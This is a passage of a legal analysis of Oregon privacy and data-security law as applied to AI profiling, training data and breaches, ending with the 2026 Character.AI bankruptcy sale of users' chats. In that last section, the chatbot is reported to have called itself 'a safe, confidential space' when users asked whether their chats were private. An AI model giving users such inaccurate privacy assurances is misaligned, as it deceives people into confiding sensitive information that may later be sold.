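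4. Risk: the model may score someone on another person's eviction, or score one ethnic group lower without good reason. As safeguards, the landlord could compare scores across groups and have an agent check the records behind every low score.
5. Proportionality: the model may work as well with monthly income as with full bank statements. Deidentified records might be enough to train it, but the landlord can't score a named applicant without using her data.
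6. Context: applicants expect a landlord to check their income, but not to analyze how they browsed its listings. The checklist also asks about any "power differential", which is large when someone needs a home.
7. Records: the landlord notes who wrote and approved each version, and involves more than one person.

The fourth and fifth items would probably do the most good, because they can lead the landlord to change the model. But neither the statute nor the checklist has a rule for what must happen if the risks exceed the benefits. The department tells companies that heightened-risk processing "isn't illegal" and that they need to assess it and keep the record. A landlord could conclude in a candid assessment that the scoring is unfair to some applicants and still have met its duty under this section, though the assessment would be useful evidence for the Attorney General.

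The guidance describes the duty to assess profiling more broadly than the statute does. It requires an assessment before any profiling, omitting the statute's condition that harm be reasonably foreseeable, which the 2024 checklist keeps. The word "before" isn't in the statute either, but it is a fair inference because the assessment must consider the people whose data the company "will process", which suggests that processing hasn't begun.

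The lawyers add that feeding consumer data into AI models "likely poses heightened risks to consumers", and they cite the complexity of generative models and the secrecy of their data and algorithms. The Act gives them some support, because its heightened-risk activities "include" the four it names, so others can qualify. But the legislature attached a condition to profiling, which suggests that it didn't consider automated analysis risky enough by itself. The lawyers' sentence works better as advice to check whether an assessment is needed than as a rule about every AI model. For example, a garden shop that uses a model to sort customers' emails by topic could reasonably conclude that it needs no assessment, provided the emails contain no sensitive data.

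### The ban on profiling people under 16

Until the end of 2025, a company could profile a consumer aged 13 to 15 for a significant decision if the teenager consented. The Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2008* (2025) removed the consent exception and extended the ban on such profiling to everyone under 16. According to the bill's history at LegiPlex, it passed both chambers with no votes against, Governor Kotek signed it on 3 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

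The ban applies only if the company actually knows the person is under 16 or "willfully disregards" whether she is. Two of the Oregon Department of Justice's explanations overstate the new law. Its enforcement report says the bill's matching ban on selling young people's data covers anyone a company "should have known" was under 16, which is a stricter test than the statute's. Its business FAQ says companies can't use the data of under-16s for "profiling", without limiting this to significant decisions. Under the law, a homework app can still predict which math topics a 14-year-old will find hard, but a scholarship site can't use a similar prediction to decide whether she gets an award.

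House Bill 2008 also bans the sale of precise location data about people of any age, even if they consent. A data broker therefore can't sell a landlord rental applicants' location histories. But the ban doesn't cover use, so a company can still score people using location data it collects itself with their consent.

### The failed ban on profiling with sensitive data

A stricter bill, the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3899* (2025), did not pass. It would have barred companies from using sensitive data to profile anyone for a significant decision, "whether the controller has the consumer's consent or not", and banned all sales of sensitive data. It would also have lowered the Act's main threshold from 100,000 consumers to 35,000, so that the Act covered many more landlords.

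The profiling ban lost support before the legislature could vote on it. The Oregon Legislature's *HB 3899 -1 Amendment Request* proposed replacing it with a rule that companies could collect and process sensitive data only where "strictly necessary" for a product or service the consumer had requested. The request also included limits on under-16s' data and on sales of location data, similar to those in House Bill 2008, and it used the "should have known" test that now appears in the enforcement report.

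EPIC and Consumer Reports backed the amended version. They argued that Oregon's existing limit on collection is weak because companies write their own purposes into privacy notices that few people read. They added that consent doesn't solve this when refusing means going without. They were writing about teenagers who must take the SAT, but the point applies at least as well to someone who needs an apartment. The best counterargument is that the Privacy Act already requires consent to be "freely given", so a landlord who refuses to consider anyone who withholds health data may not have valid consent.

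The bill had one public hearing, on 18 March 2025, and was still in committee when the session ended on 28 June, according to Open States' *HB 3899*. The Privacy Act therefore still allows a landlord to include an adult applicant's health or immigration status in a score if she consents, although discrimination law may forbid what the landlord does with the score.

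## Data security, enforcement and the sale of Character.AI's chats

The Oregon Department of Justice addressed data security in one paragraph of the guidance, applying the Information Protection Act to AI developers, their data suppliers and their users. That Act covers more organizations than the Privacy Act but far fewer kinds of data.

### What the Information Protection Act protects

Under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Definitions for ORS 646A.600 to 646A.628*, a consumer is any Oregon resident. The Information Protection Act therefore protects employees and job applicants, whom the Privacy Act leaves out. It also binds public bodies and people who hold data through volunteer work.

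"Personal information" is a much narrower term than the Privacy Act's "personal data". It mainly means a person's name together with any of these:

- a Social Security number;
- a driver's license, state identification or passport number;
- a bank account or card number, with any code needed to use it;
- a fingerprint, iris scan or similar measurement that a business uses to authenticate the person;
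- a health insurance number, with another identifier that the insurer uses;
- information about the person's medical history, condition, diagnosis or treatment.

A username counts too if the password comes with it. Items on the list can count without a name if they would let someone commit identity theft. Encrypted items don't count unless the thief also has the key.

If the fitness company's file includes the runner's name, her note "asthma bad today" is personal information under the Information Protection Act. A GPS map of her run isn't, although the Privacy Act treats it as sensitive. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts under a nickname has revealed something more damaging than a passport number, but the Information Protection Act probably doesn't cover that either, because it is of little use to an identity thief.

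A breach of security is an "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" that materially compromises personal information. A hacker who copies a training file causes one. The case is harder to classify when a chatbot has memorized a named patient's diagnosis and repeats it to a stranger. The stranger was allowed to use the chatbot but not to obtain the diagnosis, so the acquisition looks unauthorized. The company could invoke an exception for inadvertent acquisitions that cause no harm or threat. The legislature probably had in mind an employee who opens the wrong file, and the exception wouldn't cover a stranger who extracted the diagnosis on purpose.

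### Required safeguards

Companies must maintain "reasonable safeguards", and their vendors have the same duty. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Requirement to develop safeguards for personal information*, a company can comply by running a security program with three parts:

- administrative safeguards, such as putting someone in charge, training staff, reviewing who has access, and choosing capable service providers and binding them by contract;
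- technical safeguards, such as looking for weaknesses in software, installing security updates and monitoring for attacks;
- physical safeguards, such as preventing unauthorized access and destroying data that the company no longer needs.

A company can instead follow the federal security rules for health or financial data, if those rules apply to the information, or another law that gives the information more protection. A small business needs only safeguards that suit its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data.

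The duty to destroy data matters most for AI developers because engineers tend to copy training files many times. Once the fitness company no longer needs the health notes, it must erase every copy so that nobody can read or reconstruct them. That duty is harder to meet if a model can still reproduce a note. The company could answer that it still needs the model for its business, and the statute requires a business to dispose only of information it no longer needs.

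The Privacy Act extends these safeguards to all personal data, at a level appropriate to its volume and nature, so a company it covers must also protect the GPS maps and the nicknamed chats. But the Act doesn't extend the duty to notify people of a breach. If hackers stole only the maps, the company might not have to tell the runners, even if it had failed to protect the data.

### Breach notices

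When a breach involves personal information, ORS 646A.604 requires the company to notify the affected consumers without unreasonable delay, and no later than 45 days after it discovers the breach or learns of it from someone else. It must also notify the Attorney General if the breach affects more than 250 consumers, and the national credit-reporting companies if it affects more than 1,000. Police can ask for a delay if notice would hinder a criminal investigation.

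A vendor that discovers a breach has 10 days to tell the company it works for. So if hackers break into the vendor that runs an online shop's chatbot, the shop's customers might wait 55 days after the vendor discovers the breach to hear about it. The vendor must also notify the Attorney General if the breach affects more than 250 consumers or a number it can't determine, unless the shop has already done so.

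A company doesn't have to notify consumers of a breach if it investigates and reasonably concludes that they are unlikely to suffer harm. It must put that conclusion in writing and keep it for five years. This gives the company considerable discretion, since it judges the harm from its own breach.

### Penalties and promises

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Privacy Act. A court can order a company to stop a violation and could impose a penalty of up to $7,500 for each one. The Act has no rule for counting violations. If the fitness company trained on the notes of 150,000 users without consent, the theoretical maximum penalty would be $1.125 billion counting each user as a violation, or $7,500 counting the training run as one.

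Until the end of 2025, the Attorney General had to give a company 30 days to fix any fixable violation before going to court. The Attorney General can now sue without waiting. The change is important for AI training because a company can rewrite a privacy notice in 30 days but may not be able to remove people's data from a model.

Oregon DOJ enforces the Information Protection Act through the Trade Practices Act, under ORS 646.607(9). The guidance also relies on the Trade Practices Act for companies too small for the Privacy Act to cover. Under ORS 646.607(12), a company acts unlawfully if it publishes a statement about how it will use, disclose or delete consumers' information and then does something materially different. If a startup with 20,000 Oregon users publicly promises never to train on their messages, training on them would be unlawful even though the Privacy Act doesn't cover the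 startup.

The fallback provision in the Trade Practices Act has a higher maximum penalty than the Privacy Act, at $25,000 for each willful violation. But it depends on the company having made a promise, so the Attorney General has little to enforce against a small startup that publishes nothing about training. Consumers can't sue under this provision either, because the Trade Practices Act allows private lawsuits only over the practices listed in a different section, ORS 646.608.

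### Complaints in the first year

Oregon DOJ received 110 complaints in the Privacy Act's first six months and 214 in its first year, of which 130 were relevant to the Act. It closed 38 matters that year. Many of the early complaints were about data brokers, especially websites that sell background reports. Deletion was the right that consumers most often said companies had denied them. The department wrote to companies about problems such as privacy notices that left out Oregonians' rights and opt-out procedures that were missing or hard to use.

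AI training and profiling were not among those main subjects, but that is weak evidence about how companies behave. Consumers can see that a broker has published their address but can't see that a developer has trained a model on their messages, so an office that relies on complaints will tend to find the visible violations.

### Federal limits on Oregon's laws

No federal statute appears to displace either Oregon Act as a whole. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The two Acts are also poor targets for such a challenge because they regulate how companies handle data, whatever technology they use.

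Federal bankruptcy law is a more immediate constraint. A bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and its users' data may be among its most valuable assets. Oregon faced this problem in the autumn of 2026, when the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI put itself up for sale.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, including cartoon heroes, celebrities and therapists. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice two days later with nine conditions for any sale. The states wanted effective age checks and the removal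 of characters that pose as doctors or lawyers. They also wanted a ban on using chats to train models in ways users had not consented to, which is close to the rule on previously collected data in Rosenblum's guidance.

Oregon joined the notice. Attorney General Rayfield warned against using bankruptcy to sell "highly personal information to the highest bidder", as Nguyen (2026) reported in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*.

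The US Trustee's office, the part of the US Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous", according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). It also told the court that the chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space" when users asked whether their conversations were private.

The court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser who tells the judge how a sale would affect users but can't block it. The US Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

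The states had less success with the terms of the sale. On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract for the app contained none of the nine conditions. On 14 November, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as the opening bidder.

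Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million. The signed contract called for a court order that would transfer the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' consent and age checks expired when the sale closed.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, including Rayfield, objected to the sale. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The coalition asked the court to reject the bidder and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*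 (2026). The next day the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, after it had disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was backing it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a $20 million license to some of the company's intellectual property. Both deals need the judge's approval, and he has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

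The states got part of what they wanted. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. Adults' chats, including those with "therapist" characters, will move with the platform.

The exclusion of minors is also incomplete. The 2.1 million figure counts accounts registered to minors, and the states believe many more children are registered as adults. The company didn't say in its announcement what would happen to the chats it was holding back. The buyer also gets the AI models, so if Character.AI trained them on minors' chats, removing the accounts won't undo that training.

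### The laws the states rely on

The coalition argued in its objection that state law "bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The states rely on their laws against unfair and deceptive practices, on state laws about companion chatbots, and on COPPA, the federal law that requires a parent's permission before a company shares data about a child under 13.

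State law matters here partly because of the Bankruptcy Code. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy prohibits transferring personal information to outsiders, section 363 allows a sale that conflicts with the policy only after an ombudsman is appointed and the court holds a hearing. The judge must also find that nobody has shown that the sale would violate other applicable law, so an attorney general can stop the sale by proving that it would violate state law.

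Oregon's Privacy Act does little to restrict the sale of Character.AI's chats, because its definition of a sale excludes transfers in a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy in which the buyer takes control of all or part of the company's assets, including the data. Users therefore can't use their right to opt out of sales to keep their chats from Smirks and Pangs. For the same reason, the 2026 ban on selling the data of consumers under 16 wouldn't have kept minors' chats out of the auction.

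The exclusion makes sense for ordinary takeovers. Without it, the new owner of a calendar app might have to exclude the appointments of everyone who had opted out of data sales from the purchase. Character.AI makes a similar point about its own sale, saying it is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that users will keep their characters and chat histories. But the exclusion makes no exception for therapy chats and doesn't require the buyer to keep the seller's promises.

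Rayfield could rely on other parts of the Privacy Act. Disclosing data is a form of processing, so the consent rule for sensitive data applies. A user who agreed to let Character.AI store her chats about depression did not obviously agree to let it give them to an unknown company. The argument is serious, but a court might hesitate to accept it because it would require new consent in almost every takeover of a health app and leave the exclusion with little effect.

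The guidance's fallback, the Trade Practices Act, may work better. Under that Act, the test is whether the company's conduct is materially inconsistent with its published statement, so the Privacy Act's definition of a sale doesn't settle the question. Character.AI's privacy policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". An ordinary user would probably think that a company exchanging her chats and the rest of its business for millions of dollars was selling them. The company could reply that the policy used "sell" in its technical sense and that other passages allowed transfers.

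The chatbot's assurances of confidentiality strengthen the states' case. Oregon DOJ warned in the guidance that companies may be liable if their chatbots give consumers inaccurate information. A court might still doubt that an improvised answer in a private chat is a statement "published" on a website. The assurances may therefore fit better under the Trade Practices Act's general ban on misrepresenting a service.

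### Whether the buyer would be bound

Duncan (2026) writes in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* that the buyer of the chats would have no obligation to honor deletion requests. That is a fair description of the contract, but it is too sweeping for Oregonians, because the Privacy Act would probably apply to the buyer. Smirks and Pangs will be the controller of the chats once the sale closes. If Oregon's share of the roughly 19 million remaining accounts matches its share of the US population, about 1.25 percent, it has well over 200,000 of them, about twice the Act's main threshold for coverage.

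Smirks and Pangs would then need its own privacy notice, consent for sensitive data and a way for people to delete their chats. The statute imposes these duties regardless of the contract. Bankruptcy courts can free a buyer from many claims about what the seller did, but the buyer must normally still follow the law after the sale. If Smirks and Pangs later sold chats to a data broker, that would be a sale under the Privacy Act, and users could opt out.

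However, the protection has gaps. The new owner could argue that its own privacy notice sets the permitted purposes, as with any bought data set, and that the court has already removed the need for further consent. Because it got the old chats from Character.AI and not from the users, it could also try to keep them for internal research after a deletion request. If it sold the whole platform, the exclusion for acquisitions would apply again.

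The company expects to close the sale on or about 31 December, and the Privacy Act gives it up to 45 days to answer a deletion request. Users who asked after 16 November may therefore not have their chats deleted before the transfer.

Judge Shannon could close most of these gaps by requiring the buyer to honor the old privacy policy and delete chats on request. But under the contract signed in November, the sale order could not impose obligations that the buyer had not accepted. If that term still applied after the auction, Smirks and Pangs might be able to withdraw over such requirements, and the platform would then go to the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings.
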